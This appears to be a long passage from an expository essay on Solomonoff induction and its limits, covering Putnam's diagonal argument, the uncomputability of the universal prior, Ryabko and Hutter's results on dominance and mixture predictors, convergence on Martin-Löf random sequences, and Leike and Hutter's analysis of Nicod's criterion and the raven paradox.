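One participant in the debate over malign priors wanted to replace Solomonoff's method with a version that a computer can run. Anyone who wants actual predictions has to do the same, because no program computes M. But the guarantees about total loss and convergence were proved for M. If no computable predictor can match these guarantees, it is unclear how they apply to a reasoner that has to compute its beliefs. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can match them.

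### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. As Sterkenburg recounts, Putnam thought an adequate definition would amount to a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, and Putnam proved that nothing can meet both requirements.

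For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence D one bit at a time. At each step, we compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. If it is below one half, we make the next bit a 1, and otherwise we make it a 0. The predictor then never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. D is computable because a program can run the predictor and choose each bit this way.

For Laplace's rule, the first six steps are as follows.

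| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit of D | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The alternation continues forever. After 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than a fair coin would, while the rule "alternate, starting with 0" has lost nothing.

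Adding the missing pattern to the predictor changes D but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence. It gives an initial 0 a probability of 0.75, so its D starts with a 1. That rules out the alternating sequence and leaves only Laplace's rule, and D continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. One could add this sequence too, but the new mixture would have another D.

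A program can approximate a probability to any desired accuracy but may be unable to tell whether it is exactly one half. Estimates accurate to within 0.05 are enough to ensure that the predictor gives each bit of D a probability of at most 0.55.

A predictor that gives each bit of D probability at most 1/2 gives the first n bits probability at most 2^−n. The measure that puts all its probability on D gives those bits probability 1. As n grows, the ratio of the first probability to the second falls below every positive constant, so no computable prior dominates every computable measure.

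Carnap replied that inductive logic need only learn "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example of a computable pattern was that the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. This reply doesn't work for Laplace's rule, which fails to learn the alternating sequence even though each bit depends only on the one before. The reply is more persuasive for a predictor that learns every law of finite span, because the D for that predictor follows no such law and may be a sequence that nobody would ever meet.

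Putnam believed that ordinary scientific method escapes the argument. Scientists can use the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, and they will eventually settle on the true one if anyone proposes it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg objects that this method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so a computable supply must miss some. A Bayesian who could draw on an uncomputable supply would do as well as Putnam's scientists. The limit therefore applies to every method of prediction, whether or not it uses a prior.

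A computable predictor can still have the guarantee against a narrower class of rivals. For example, a program can go through all programs, give each a time limit that grows with the square of the length of the data, and replace any that exceeds its limit with a fair coin. A mixture of the results is computable and dominates every measure that some program can calculate within the limit, so the mixture's D must take longer than the limit to compute. The mixture is much slower than the rivals it dominates, so the guarantee suits a reasoner with far more computing power than its rivals need.

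### Levin's escape and its limits

Levin's semimeasures avoid the diagonal argument in the same way that computer programs do. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, so it would have to be on the list, but it differs from every function there. This contradiction disappears if the list also includes functions that sometimes run forever. If g is the seventh function on that list, computing g(7) requires first computing g(7), so the computation never ends.

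Similarly, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures can contain universal priors such as M. Putnam's construction fails against M because a program would have to determine which of M(x0) and M(x1) is smaller. The program can only estimate these values from below, and the smaller estimate may later overtake the larger.

But a reasoner predicts with the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x). As the estimates of the numerator and the denominator rise, the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter first proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, which adapts Putnam's original argument.

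Suppose, for contradiction, that a program can take any string and print estimates that rise towards M's probability that the next bit is 1. We run it in parallel on the empty string, 1, 11, 111 and so on until an estimate exceeds one half. This must happen, because the sequence of all 1s is computable, so M's probability of another 1 tends to 1 along it. Since the estimates never fall, the true probability for that string is also above one half. We write down that string followed by a 0.

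Now search the same way among the strings that continue from that 0 with more and more 1s. The search succeeds again, because a sequence that ends in endless 1s is computable whatever came before. Write another 0 at the point it finds, and repeat. The result is a sequence of the form

1…1 0 1…1 0 1…1 0 …

Every search ends, so a program can print the entire sequence, and M's total loss on it must be finite. But M assigned each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, so each 0 adds more than one bit of loss and the total is infinite. The supposed program therefore can't exist.

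M's predictions are only limit computable. A program can print estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) lists similar results for other versions of the prior. Two changes make M an ordinary probability measure but also make it harder to approximate. Rescaling M so that its next-bit probabilities sum to 1 makes the prior itself only limit computable. Leaving out computations that stop printing produces a prior that, for some universal machines, isn't even limit computable.

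Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's construction also works if we widen the class again to count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. For any given limit-computable predictor, one can use a halting oracle to build a limit-computable sequence on which that predictor fails. The same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

M still has bounded regret against every computable predictor. But the optimality defence also made M look like the best method available to us, and M isn't available. Schurz counted only accessible methods as relevant. He wanted to exclude clairvoyant predictors, but his standard also excludes M. Ebtekar and colleagues, who build on Schurz's idea, accept that M is not a practical algorithm and defend it as the optimum in the limit of infinite computing power.

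Logical inductors are computable, so the diagonal argument applies to them too. The market's prices for sentences of the form "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" approach 50 cents, so it loses about one bit on each forever, while a program can find out which are true by running the market. Only the market's limiting prices dominate M, and no program can compute them.

### Neth's dilemma

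A common way to approximate M is to run only programs up to a certain length for a limited time, and to predict with those that reproduce the data so far. The estimates approach M as the limits grow, but a reasoner who needs a prediction has to stop at some finite limit. Sterkenburg points out that the reasoner can only follow a computable rule for when to stop, and that such a rule makes the whole procedure a single computable predictor, even if the reasoner plans to spend more time on each later prediction. Putnam's argument therefore applies to the procedure.

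Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer the objection that M is uncomputable by pointing to such approximations, and the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by pointing to convergence. Neth argues that they can't give both answers. Two Solomonoff priors converge because they dominate each other, so neither gives probability 0 to an event to which the other gives positive probability. This can fail for two computable approximations, because each gives probability 0 to its own D but may give positive probability to the other's.

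Suppose predictor B is a fair coin, and predictor A gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to "every bit is 1". If the data are all 1s, their disagreement grows as more data arrive, because A becomes nearly certain that every later bit will be 1 while B continues to give that probability 0. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart: if one predictor gives positive probability to something another gives probability 0, it must also give positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement. In this example, A gives that outcome probability one half.

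A fair coin is a very crude approximation to M, and any serious approximation would include the hypothesis "every bit is 1". But the same problem arises for any computable B, however refined. Let A give half its weight to B and half to B's own D. A is also computable, and it assigns probability one half to ending in maximal disagreement with B. In practice, A and B could come from different time limits on one machine or from two different machines. If one machine favours green and the other favours grue, their disagreement might never go away.

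One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability 0. Neth objects that these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, while the attraction of Solomonoff's method was that it ruled out none. This problem seems less serious than Neth suggests, because anyone who uses a single computable predictor already rules out some computable sequences. But the agreement would then come from a shared assumption about the world, and critics of M say that M always needed such an assumption.

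Another reply is that the approximations are only calculating tools, and that the reasoner's real beliefs are the probabilities given by M. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if a reasoner could adopt an uncomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent can. If every prediction a person makes and acts on comes from an algorithm, it is hard to see what would make M's probabilities that person's beliefs.

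This is a problem for anyone who recommends Solomonoff's prior because they consider it objective, but not for a subjective Bayesian, who never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions.

### An ideal that nobody can reach

Solomonoff accepted that his prior was uncomputable, but wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Many ideals are useful in this way. Nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but people can still use the ideal of consistency to decide what to do when they notice a contradiction.

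A predictor that no one can run can also be a useful standard of comparison in proofs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, compare M with Bayesian statistical models. For each model in a large class of computable models, they construct a machine that assigns data the same probability as the model, up to a constant factor. M therefore loses at most a fixed number of bits more than the model, however much data arrives. If the model is well-behaved and has d adjustable parameters, then after n independent observations M's loss exceeds that of the best parameter setting by at most about (d/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. With one parameter and a million observations, that is about 10 bits plus the constant. The bound doesn't imply that the model's predictions resemble M's.

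The ideal can guide the choice of method only if it makes some computable predictors better than others. Sterkenburg argues that approximating a Solomonoff prior can't distinguish them, because every computable predictor approximates one for some choice of machine and limits on computation. This includes a contrarian version of Laplace's rule, which after a thousand 1s gives another 1 a probability of 1/1002. We can build a universal machine that generates bits by the contrarian rule if its input starts with 0. If its input starts with 1, it waits a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. If we cut off all computations before a trillion steps, only the contrarian rule contributes to the predictions.

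Sterkenburg uses this point mainly against the idea that progress in machine learning is progress towards Solomonoff's ideal, since one could describe the field that way whatever methods it had developed. He finds the advice to approximate the ideal nearly as empty. It leaves open which of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approximate and which approximations are better in the short term, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

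A defender can answer that we should choose the machine first and then try to approximate its prior. The contrarian rule would then no longer qualify so easily, though the choice of machine would still need defending. This advice also assumes that getting closer to the ideal preserves some of its guarantee, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* investigates how much. It measures closeness by the approximation's average extra log loss when the ideal mixture generates the data. Suppose the mixture gives some opening string a probability of one in a million. An approximation could copy the mixture everywhere except on one continuation of that string, where it treats the next 10,000 bits as coin tosses. Its average extra loss is at most 0.01 bits. But if the actual data begin with that string and follow that continuation, the approximation predicts no better than a coin for 10,000 steps.

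More generally, if the average extra loss is η and an environment has prior weight w, the added prediction error in that environment can be as large as a constant times η/w. The prior-weighted average of this added error is only about η. However, a computable predictor must have infinite average extra loss when compared with the full universal mixture over an infinite future. If that loss were finite, these bounds would make the predictor's total error finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's D shows is impossible. The loss can be finite only over a limited number of steps, or for a mixture over a smaller class of environments.

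Some researchers think neural networks trained to predict sequences already approximate Solomonoff's method. A network that achieved the lowest possible average log loss on data from many sources would predict like a Bayesian mixture of those sources. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring that mixture closer to M by training networks on the output of randomly chosen programs of limited length and running time. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a network's success depends on assumptions built into its training data and the functions it can represent, and that more computation alone doesn't change those assumptions. Sterkenburg likewise thinks it is more useful to ask which data a network's biases suit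 than to call those biases a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. The bounds in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* help explain how a network can do well on average across the kinds of data it was trained on and still fail badly on a rare kind.

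## Whether good prediction requires dominance

No computable predictor dominates every computable measure, yet some computable predictors predict very well. The simplest example is Laplace's rule, which does not dominate even the hypothesis that every bit is 1.

### Laplace's rule and the coins it learns

Laplace's rule gives a run of n 1s the probability 1/(n+1), so it has a regret of log₂(n+1) bits against the hypothesis that every bit is 1. The regret is about 10 bits after a thousand 1s and 19.9 after a million, and it grows without bound.

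The universal prior built to expect a 0 after a thousand 1s incurs a one-time penalty of 19.9 bits. If the sensible prior inside it loses 10 bits on the whole run of 1s, Laplace's rule has the smaller total loss until about the billionth 1. At step 1,001, Laplace's rule gives the actual bit a probability of 1001/1002, and the universal prior gives it about one in a billion. Laplace's rule is therefore the better choice for betting on that bit, even though it lacks the dominance guarantee.

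For some families of rivals, no prior can dominate every member. One example is the family of all coins, one for each bias between 0 and 1, even though Laplace's rule learns the bias of every coin. With probability 1, a coin of bias p produces a sequence in which the share of 1s tends to p. A prior that dominates this coin with constant c must give the set of all such sequences a probability of at least c. The sets for different biases don't overlap, so a prior can dominate at most ten coins with a constant of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred with 0.01 or more, and so on. The biases of the coins it dominates therefore form a countable list, and no countable list contains every number between 0 and 1.

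### Constants that shrink

Ryabko and Hutter (2006) weaken dominance in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* by letting the constant depend on the string's length. P dominates Q with coefficients cₙ if P(x) ≥ cₙ · Q(x) for every string x of length n.

Laplace's rule dominates every coin in this sense, with cₙ = 1/(n+1). It gives a string of n bits containing k 1s the probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. The ratio of a coin's probability for that string to Laplace's is n+1 times the coin's chance of showing exactly k 1s in n tosses. That chance is at most 1, so the ratio is at most n+1, which it reaches only if the coin always shows 1 or always shows 0. On 1,000 tosses with 500 1s, the regret of Laplace's rule against a fair coin is only about 4.7 bits.

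The coefficients can't shrink too fast for dominance to guarantee learning. The fair coin never learns anything, yet it dominates every measure with cₙ = 2^−n, because no probability exceeds 1. P's regret after n steps is at most log₂(1/cₙ) bits, so its average regret per step is at most log₂(1/cₙ)/n, a bound that is tighter when the coefficients shrink more slowly. For Laplace's rule, the average is at most about 0.01 bits after a thousand steps and 0.00002 after a million. Ryabko and Hutter derive the following guarantees.

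| Behaviour of the coefficients cₙ | What follows if Q generates the data |
|---|---|
| They stay above a positive constant | P's probabilities for all future events converge to Q's, with probability 1 |
| They shrink like 1/n, or like any fixed power of 1/n | P's average error about the next bit tends to 0, with probability 1 |
| They shrink more slowly than any exponential | P's expected average error about the next bit tends to 0 |
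| They shrink like 2^−n | Nothing |

A predictor can have a small average error and still make infinitely many bad predictions. Suppose a predictor is certain of a 1 at every step except steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives a 1 a probability of one half. On an endless run of 1s, it loses 6 bits in the first million steps, less than a third of what Laplace's rule loses, but its predictions never converge. Ryabko and Hutter space the bad steps even further apart to prove that no coefficients that shrink to zero, however slowly, ensure convergence at every step. When a coin generates the data, Laplace's rule does converge at every step, but this follows from observed frequencies settling down, not from its coefficients alone.

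Ryabko and Hutter left open whether any condition on the coefficients is necessary for prediction. They suspected that a condition on every string is too strong, and a simple example supports this. Let P predict like a fair coin, except that it gives a 1 probability 1/4 until it has seen a 0. P gives a run of n 1s the probability 4^−n, while the coin gives it 2^−n, so P's coefficients are no better than 2^−n. But a fair coin will almost certainly show a 0 within a few tosses, and P's probabilities match the coin's from then on, so bad coefficients on strings that hardly ever occur do no harm. The expected average error, measured by relative entropy, goes to zero exactly when P's expected regret grows more slowly than n.

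### When mixing spoils a good predictor

A mixture dominates each of its components but can still predict worse than one of them. In an example from Ryabko and Hutter, every bit is a 1, and the mixture gives equal weight to two predictors. The first behaves like Laplace's rule on this sequence. The second assigns probability 1 to the next bit being a 1, except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. At each of these steps n, it assigns probability 1/√n instead.

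At step 256, Laplace's rule gives the 1 a probability of 99.6%, but the mixture gives it 9%. The mixture's probability falls to 0.6% at step 65,536 and to 0.002% at the next bad step, about 4.3 billion. This happens because the rival loses nothing between its bad steps while Laplace's rule loses a little at each step, so the rival has nearly all the weight whenever it is about to fail.

The mixture's total loss still never exceeds that of Laplace's rule by more than one bit, as dominance requires. But Laplace's rule has an infinite total loss on this sequence, so the mixture can still make infinitely many bad predictions. Universal priors avoid this problem on a run of 1s because they also dominate "every bit is 1". They have no such guarantee for a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. For such a coin, Ryabko and Hutter prove that the expected average error tends to 0, but only conjecture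 that the predictions converge at every step.

### Larger families of processes

Laplace's rule can't learn the alternating sequence because it only counts how many 1s have occurred. One can extend it by keeping a separate count for each pattern of the last k bits. In 1988 Boris Ryabko mixed these extended rules for every k. The resulting predictor is computable, and its error, averaged over time, tends to 0 on every stationary process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time. He also proved that without this averaging, no predictor's error tends to 0 on every stationary process.

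This family includes every coin, so no prior dominates all of it. However, a mixture can still predict a process well without dominating it, if it dominates close enough approximations to it. In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), Daniil Ryabko mixes only processes in which the next bit's probability is a fraction that depends on the last k bits, where k can be any whole number. There are countably many of these, so each can have a positive weight. For any stationary process, one of them has an expected loss within 0.001 bits per step of the best possible. Because the mixture dominates that approximation, it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, so its average loss also ends up within 0.001 bits of the best possible. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

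This holds far beyond stationary processes. If some predictor has an expected average error that tends to 0 on every member of a family, then so does some mixture of countably many members. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016), Daniil Ryabko shows that even when no predictor achieves this, some countable mixture of members still has the best possible worst-case average loss.

That theorem assumes that a member of the family generates the data. If the data can come from any source and the aim is only to do about as well as the best member, every mixture of the members may do worse than some predictor of another kind. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) covers both the strengths and the limits of mixtures. This result doesn't undermine the optimality defence of Solomonoff's prior, which also allows data from any source, because that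 defence concerns a countable class of rivals, and a mixture can give each of them a positive weight.

For some families of sources, no single predictor is eventually accurate on every member. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary …*, prove this for the family of sources for which some stationary predictor, possibly different for each source, is eventually accurate.

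### Convergence on individual random sequences

Solomonoff's theorem allows M to fail on sequences with probability 0, such as an endless run of 1s from a fair coin. Failing on that run seems harmless because it doesn't look like coin tosses, but failing on a sequence that does look like them would be more worrying.

Per Martin-Löf made this idea precise in 1966. A sequence is random for a measure μ if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as checking that the share of 1s tends to the right value. Levin found an equivalent definition in terms of M: a sequence is random for μ if, for every n, M's probability for the first n bits is at most a constant times μ's. The sequence 010101… isn't random for a fair coin, because the coin's probability for it halves with each bit while M's stays above a positive constant. A source produces a random sequence with probability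 1, so it was natural to expect M to converge on all of them, but a standard textbook's proof of this contained an error.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that some universal priors fail on a sequence that is random for a fair coin. Their counterexample is the mixture, described earlier, of a universal prior and a semimeasure tailored to the sequence. If the tailored semimeasure has 8/9 of the weight, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least two thirds whenever the next two bits are 01, which happens at about a quarter of all steps.

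At these steps the mixture favours the bit that actually comes, so it errs only in the sense that its probabilities don't match the coin's. Because the sequence is random, the mixture can't beat the coin by more than a fixed number of bits in total, so it must lose nearly all of these gains at other steps.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, prove that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. This includes Solomonoff's prior for every choice of machine. They point out that a mixture that converged on every random sequence would give people a reason to prefer it to other mixtures. Whether a universal prior that isn't a mixture could converge on all of them remains open.

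A slightly weaker version can be proved by building the sequence one bit at a time, choosing a 0 whenever M gives the resulting string of length n a probability of at most 2^−n, and a 1 otherwise. M then gives no initial segment of the sequence more probability than a fair coin does, so the sequence is random.

One semimeasure copies M but gives probability 0 to any string with a 1 where this rule requires a 0. It is lower semicomputable, because a program can confirm that M's probability has risen above 2^−n. It is therefore a component of M, and its share of the weight never changes because it agrees with M along the whole sequence. Each time the rule requires a 0, this component removes the probability of a 1 without adding it to that of the 0. M's probabilities for the two bits therefore keep adding up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they can't both converge to one half.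 Lattimore and Hutter need a much longer argument to show that M's probability for the actual bit doesn't converge either.

In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends the short version to any computable measure whose next-bit probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.7. Saarinen calls the bad sequences adversarial because each is defined in terms of the predictor that fails on it. These failures are narrow, since all universal priors converge on sequences that pass a stricter set of tests, which programs can carry out with a halting oracle.

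### A narrower mixture that converges

Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a mixture, W, that converges on every random sequence of every computable measure. W avoids components like the one in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, which loses probability forever. No program can list exactly the computable measures, so W's construction goes through all lower semicomputable semimeasures and admits each one in stages. It uses a candidate's values for strings of length n only after the candidate's probabilities for those strings have added up to more than 1 − 1/n. A measure passes this test at every length, but any other candidate eventually fails it and contributes probability 0 to all longer strings, so it can disturb W's predictions for only finitely many steps.

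W dominates every computable measure but not every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it isn't universal. It is therefore an argument against the widest form of dominance, not against dominance in general. Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires dominance only over the measure that generates the data, and the components W omits are the ones that cause the problem.

For the millionth candidate on the list, the bound on M's regret is about 40 bits plus a constant, while the bound on W's is about a million bits. A reasoner who cares about finite data would hardly accept the larger bound to gain W's advantage, which is convergence on sequences that have probability 0.

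The plain mixture of all computable measures also converges on every random sequence, though it is even harder to compute than M. Sterkenburg asks why someone who has given up on a computable predictor shouldn't use this mixture. It gives no probability to the data stopping, and the assumption behind it, that some computable measure generates the data, seems more natural than the assumption about semimeasures behind M. Hutter and Muchnik's theorem gives a further reason to prefer the mixture of measures.

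### Patterns in part of a sequence

Solomonoff's theorem does not cover sequences that are only partly orderly. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They remark that any child would soon learn to predict the repeated bits. Handwriting recognition is similar, since a fairly simple rule may connect each image to the right letter even if no simple rule generates the images.

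They prove that M can fail here. On some sequences of this kind, M's probability for the repeated bit doesn't tend to 1, because M keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending. Its probability for the wrong bit does tend to 0.

M can assign a high probability to a string ending. One construction of such a string starts with the empty string and a small threshold, such as 2^−100. It runs a program that estimates M from below, and whenever the estimate for one of the string's two one-bit extensions passes the threshold, it adds the other bit. Each added bit rules out more than 2^−100 of M's probability, so the string must eventually stop growing. At that point, neither extension has a probability above 2^−100. The string is far more probable than that, because a short program can carry out this procedure, print the string and then wait forever for another estimate to pass the threshold.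 Given the string, M therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to no more bits following. Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with thresholds that shrink fast enough, and then write every bit twice.

Rescaling M's two next-bit probabilities so that they sum to 1 solves the problem. The rescaled prior's probability for the repeated bit tends to 1 on every sequence of this kind. More generally, if a computable rule predicts some of a sequence's bits, abstains on the others and is never wrong, the rescaled prior's probability for the bits it predicts also tends to 1.

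In the proof, any program that breaks the rule can be stopped at its first wrong bit. The probability of x followed by a wrong bit is then at most a constant times 2^−K(x), where x is the string so far and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. M(x) also counts programs that go on printing, and 2^−K(x) becomes negligible compared with M(x) along every infinite sequence.

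Dominance can't explain the difference between the two priors. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so the rescaled prior dominates everything M dominates. M dominates a computable measure in which each odd-numbered bit is a fair coin toss and the next bit repeats it. But the regret bound covers both kinds of bits together, so it allows M unlimited loss on the repeated bits if M offsets that loss by predicting the others better than a fair coin would. The bound therefore doesn't ensure that M learns the repetition.

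The rescaled prior isn't strictly a universal prior, since it is only limit computable, but its next-bit probabilities are no harder to compute than M's. Lattimore and colleagues hoped that the length of the rule would limit the rescaled prior's total error on the predictable bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example, in which each day's sunrise comes with an unexplained extra bit, shows that this total can be infinite.

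### What only dominance provides

Predicting the next bit well doesn't require dominance over the source if one is willing to assume that the source is a coin or a stationary process. Laplace's rule is enough for a coin and Boris Ryabko's predictor for a stationary process, and both are computable. Without such an assumption, the regret of either predictor can grow in proportion to the length of the data, as it does for Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence. A predictor that dominates all computable measures has bounded regret against each computable predictor, whatever the source is.

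A reasoner also needs dominance to become confident about the whole future. A reasoner who uses Laplace's rule never becomes confident of an endless run of 1s, because the rule gives such a run a probability of 0.

Any predictor that becomes confident that a particular sequence will continue forever must dominate the hypothesis that predicts that sequence. Suppose a predictor P, after seeing the first thousand bits, gives the rest of the sequence a probability of 0.9. P's initial probability for the whole sequence, c, is then 0.9 times its probability for those thousand bits, so c is above 0. Each opening string is at least as probable as the whole sequence, so P gives each one a probability of at least c, which is what it means to dominate this hypothesis.

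For hypotheses that fix every bit, such as "every bit is 1", the test about true generalisations therefore requires dominance, but the test about expecting a regularity to continue at the next step doesn't. A reasoner that passed the generalisation test for every computable sequence would have to dominate all the corresponding hypotheses. By Putnam's diagonal argument, no computable predictor can do this.

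## Whether the violated intuitions bind a rational believer

When a prior with a dominance guarantee violates an intuitive rule, the rule may be wrong rather than the prior. Hardly anyone would defend a prior that assigns a probability near 1 to a run of a thousand 1s being about to end. It is less clear whether the rule or the prior is wrong when Solomonoff's prior M violates Nicod's criterion, which holds that a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black.

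### How a black raven can lower belief

At each step in Leike and Hutter's set-up, the reasoner sees a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. H is the hypothesis that no non-black raven ever appears. Belief in H is the share of the surviving programs' weight that belongs to those that never print a non-black raven.

Their simplest example is a universal prior that gives nearly all its weight to three sequences. The first, with weight 1/2, is an endless series of non-black non-ravens, such as green apples. The second, with weight 1/4, is an endless series of black ravens. The third, with slightly less than 1/4, is one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The first two sequences agree with H, so belief in H starts at about 75%. If the first object is a black raven, it rules out the first sequence, which provided most of the support for H. The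 other two have nearly equal weights, so belief in H falls to about 50%.

To find out when this happens in general, Leike and Hutter sort the programs that fit the observed data into five groups and add up the weight in each group.

| What the program does next | Never prints a non-black raven | Eventually prints one |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a different object from the one that appears | A | B |
| Prints the object that appears | C | D |
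| Prints nothing more | E | none |

Belief in H is (A+C+E)/(A+B+C+D+E) before the observation and C/(C+D) after it, so it falls exactly when D(A+E) is greater than BC. In the example, A is about 1/2, C and D are about 1/4, and B and E are close to 0, so D(A+E) is about 1/8 and BC is close to 0.

That prior is artificial, but the effect occurs on every universal machine. Suppose the reasoner sees black ravens forever. C stays above a positive constant because some program prints the whole sequence. D tends to 0, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0, because some short programs print their first non-black raven only after an enormous number of steps. At step t, A and B both equal 2^−K(t) up to constant factors, because a program that first departs from the sequence at step t has to specify t.

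E can be much larger. A program can start from some simple number n and print another black raven only after finding a short description of the current step number. When it reaches a number t with no description shorter than log₂ t bits, it searches forever and prints nothing more. The program contains n but not t, so it can be far shorter than any program that specifies t. It also counts in favour of H, because its output stops without a non-black raven. If another black raven then appears, that observation rules out the program, and belief in H can fall.

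Leike and Hutter prove that M's belief in H falls at infinitely many steps. These falls must shrink towards zero, because the belief still tends to 1.

If M's next-symbol probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, programs that stop no longer matter and E is 0. A and B then shrink at the same rate, while D tends to 0 and C doesn't. So from some step on, BC is greater than AD and every black raven raises belief in H. The theorem doesn't determine when that step comes.

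Even the rescaled prior violates Nicod's criterion after a long enough run of green apples. By then, nearly all its weight is on "apples forever", which agrees with H. A black raven would refute that hypothesis, and at least a fixed share of the programs that predicted the raven go on to print a non-black one. A reasoner who had expected never to see a raven could sensibly lose some confidence in H after seeing a black one. Leike and Hutter repeat this construction to build an uncomputable sequence on which the rescaled prior's belief in H falls infinitely often.

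They don't settle the random case, where each object is equally likely to be any of the three kinds that H allows. In that case, all the terms in the comparison shrink at the same rate, so whether a given observation raises or lowers belief depends on the machine and on which objects come up.

### Good's crows and Hempel's reply

Nicod's criterion can fail without universal machines. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, Good (1967) imagines that we know we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black crow.

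The chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and 1 in 1,000 in the second. If the two worlds were equally likely at the start, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

Good also explains why the criterion seems true. The observation has two parts, that the bird is a crow and that it is black. Learning that it is a crow divides the odds on the first world by about ten, because crows are rarer there. Learning that this crow is black multiplies the odds by 1.001, because all crows are black in the first world and 1,000 out of 1,001 are black in the second. Learning that a known crow is black can never count against "all crows are black". People who find Nicod's criterion obvious may be imagining choosing a crow first and then checking its colour.

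M also satisfies this restricted version of the criterion. Once the reasoner knows that there is a next object and that it is a raven, learning that it is black eliminates only programs that contradict H. Late in an endless run of black ravens, the probability M assigns to H falls only because the reasoner learns that another object exists.

Carl Hempel made Nicod's criterion famous through a paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". By the criterion, a green apple supports the second statement, so it must also support the first. Hempel did not accept Good's example. In *The White Shoe* (1967), he replied that the criterion concerns only the information that some object is a crow and is black. Good's reasoner also knows how many birds of each kind the two worlds contain, and Hempel thought it obvious that extra information can reverse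 the effect of an observation.

Hempel is right that Good's example depends on background knowledge. But his defence requires a way to say what a black raven supports when the reasoner knows nothing else, and for a Bayesian that depends on the prior. In the example with the three sequences, the black raven is the first observation, and belief in H still falls. A defender could say that this prior has background information built into it, but would then have to identify a prior without any, which is as hard as identifying a natural universal machine.

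Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is false as a general rule. They would rather give up the criterion than accept the conclusion it leads to, that a green apple supports the law that all ravens are black. Many Bayesians accept this conclusion, but say that the support is tiny because there are far more non-black things than ravens. Leike and Hutter add that finding a black raven in a friend's collection of atypical objects would hardly persuade anyone of the law. The question is still open among philosophers, and Karmon (2026) calls the assumptions behind the paradox "seemingly plausible".

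Good's crow example refutes the unrestricted rule, but it doesn't justify every fall in belief that breaks the rule. The fall in his example follows from known facts about the two worlds, while the fall in the three-sequence example follows from somebody's choice to give a weight of almost 1/4 to one black raven followed by endless non-black ones. Both examples apply Bayes' rule correctly, but only Good's gives a reason for the starting probabilities.

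### Certainty about the numbers

The Gaifman condition is harder to dismiss. It requires the probability of a generalisation to equal the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold. Suppose a reasoner is certain that exactly one raven in an endless sequence is white, but gives each particular raven probability 0 of being the white one. For every n, the first n ravens are all black with probability 1, while "all ravens are black" has probability 0. The Gaifman condition rules out these beliefs, under which no number of black ravens would weaken the reasoner's certainty that one is white.

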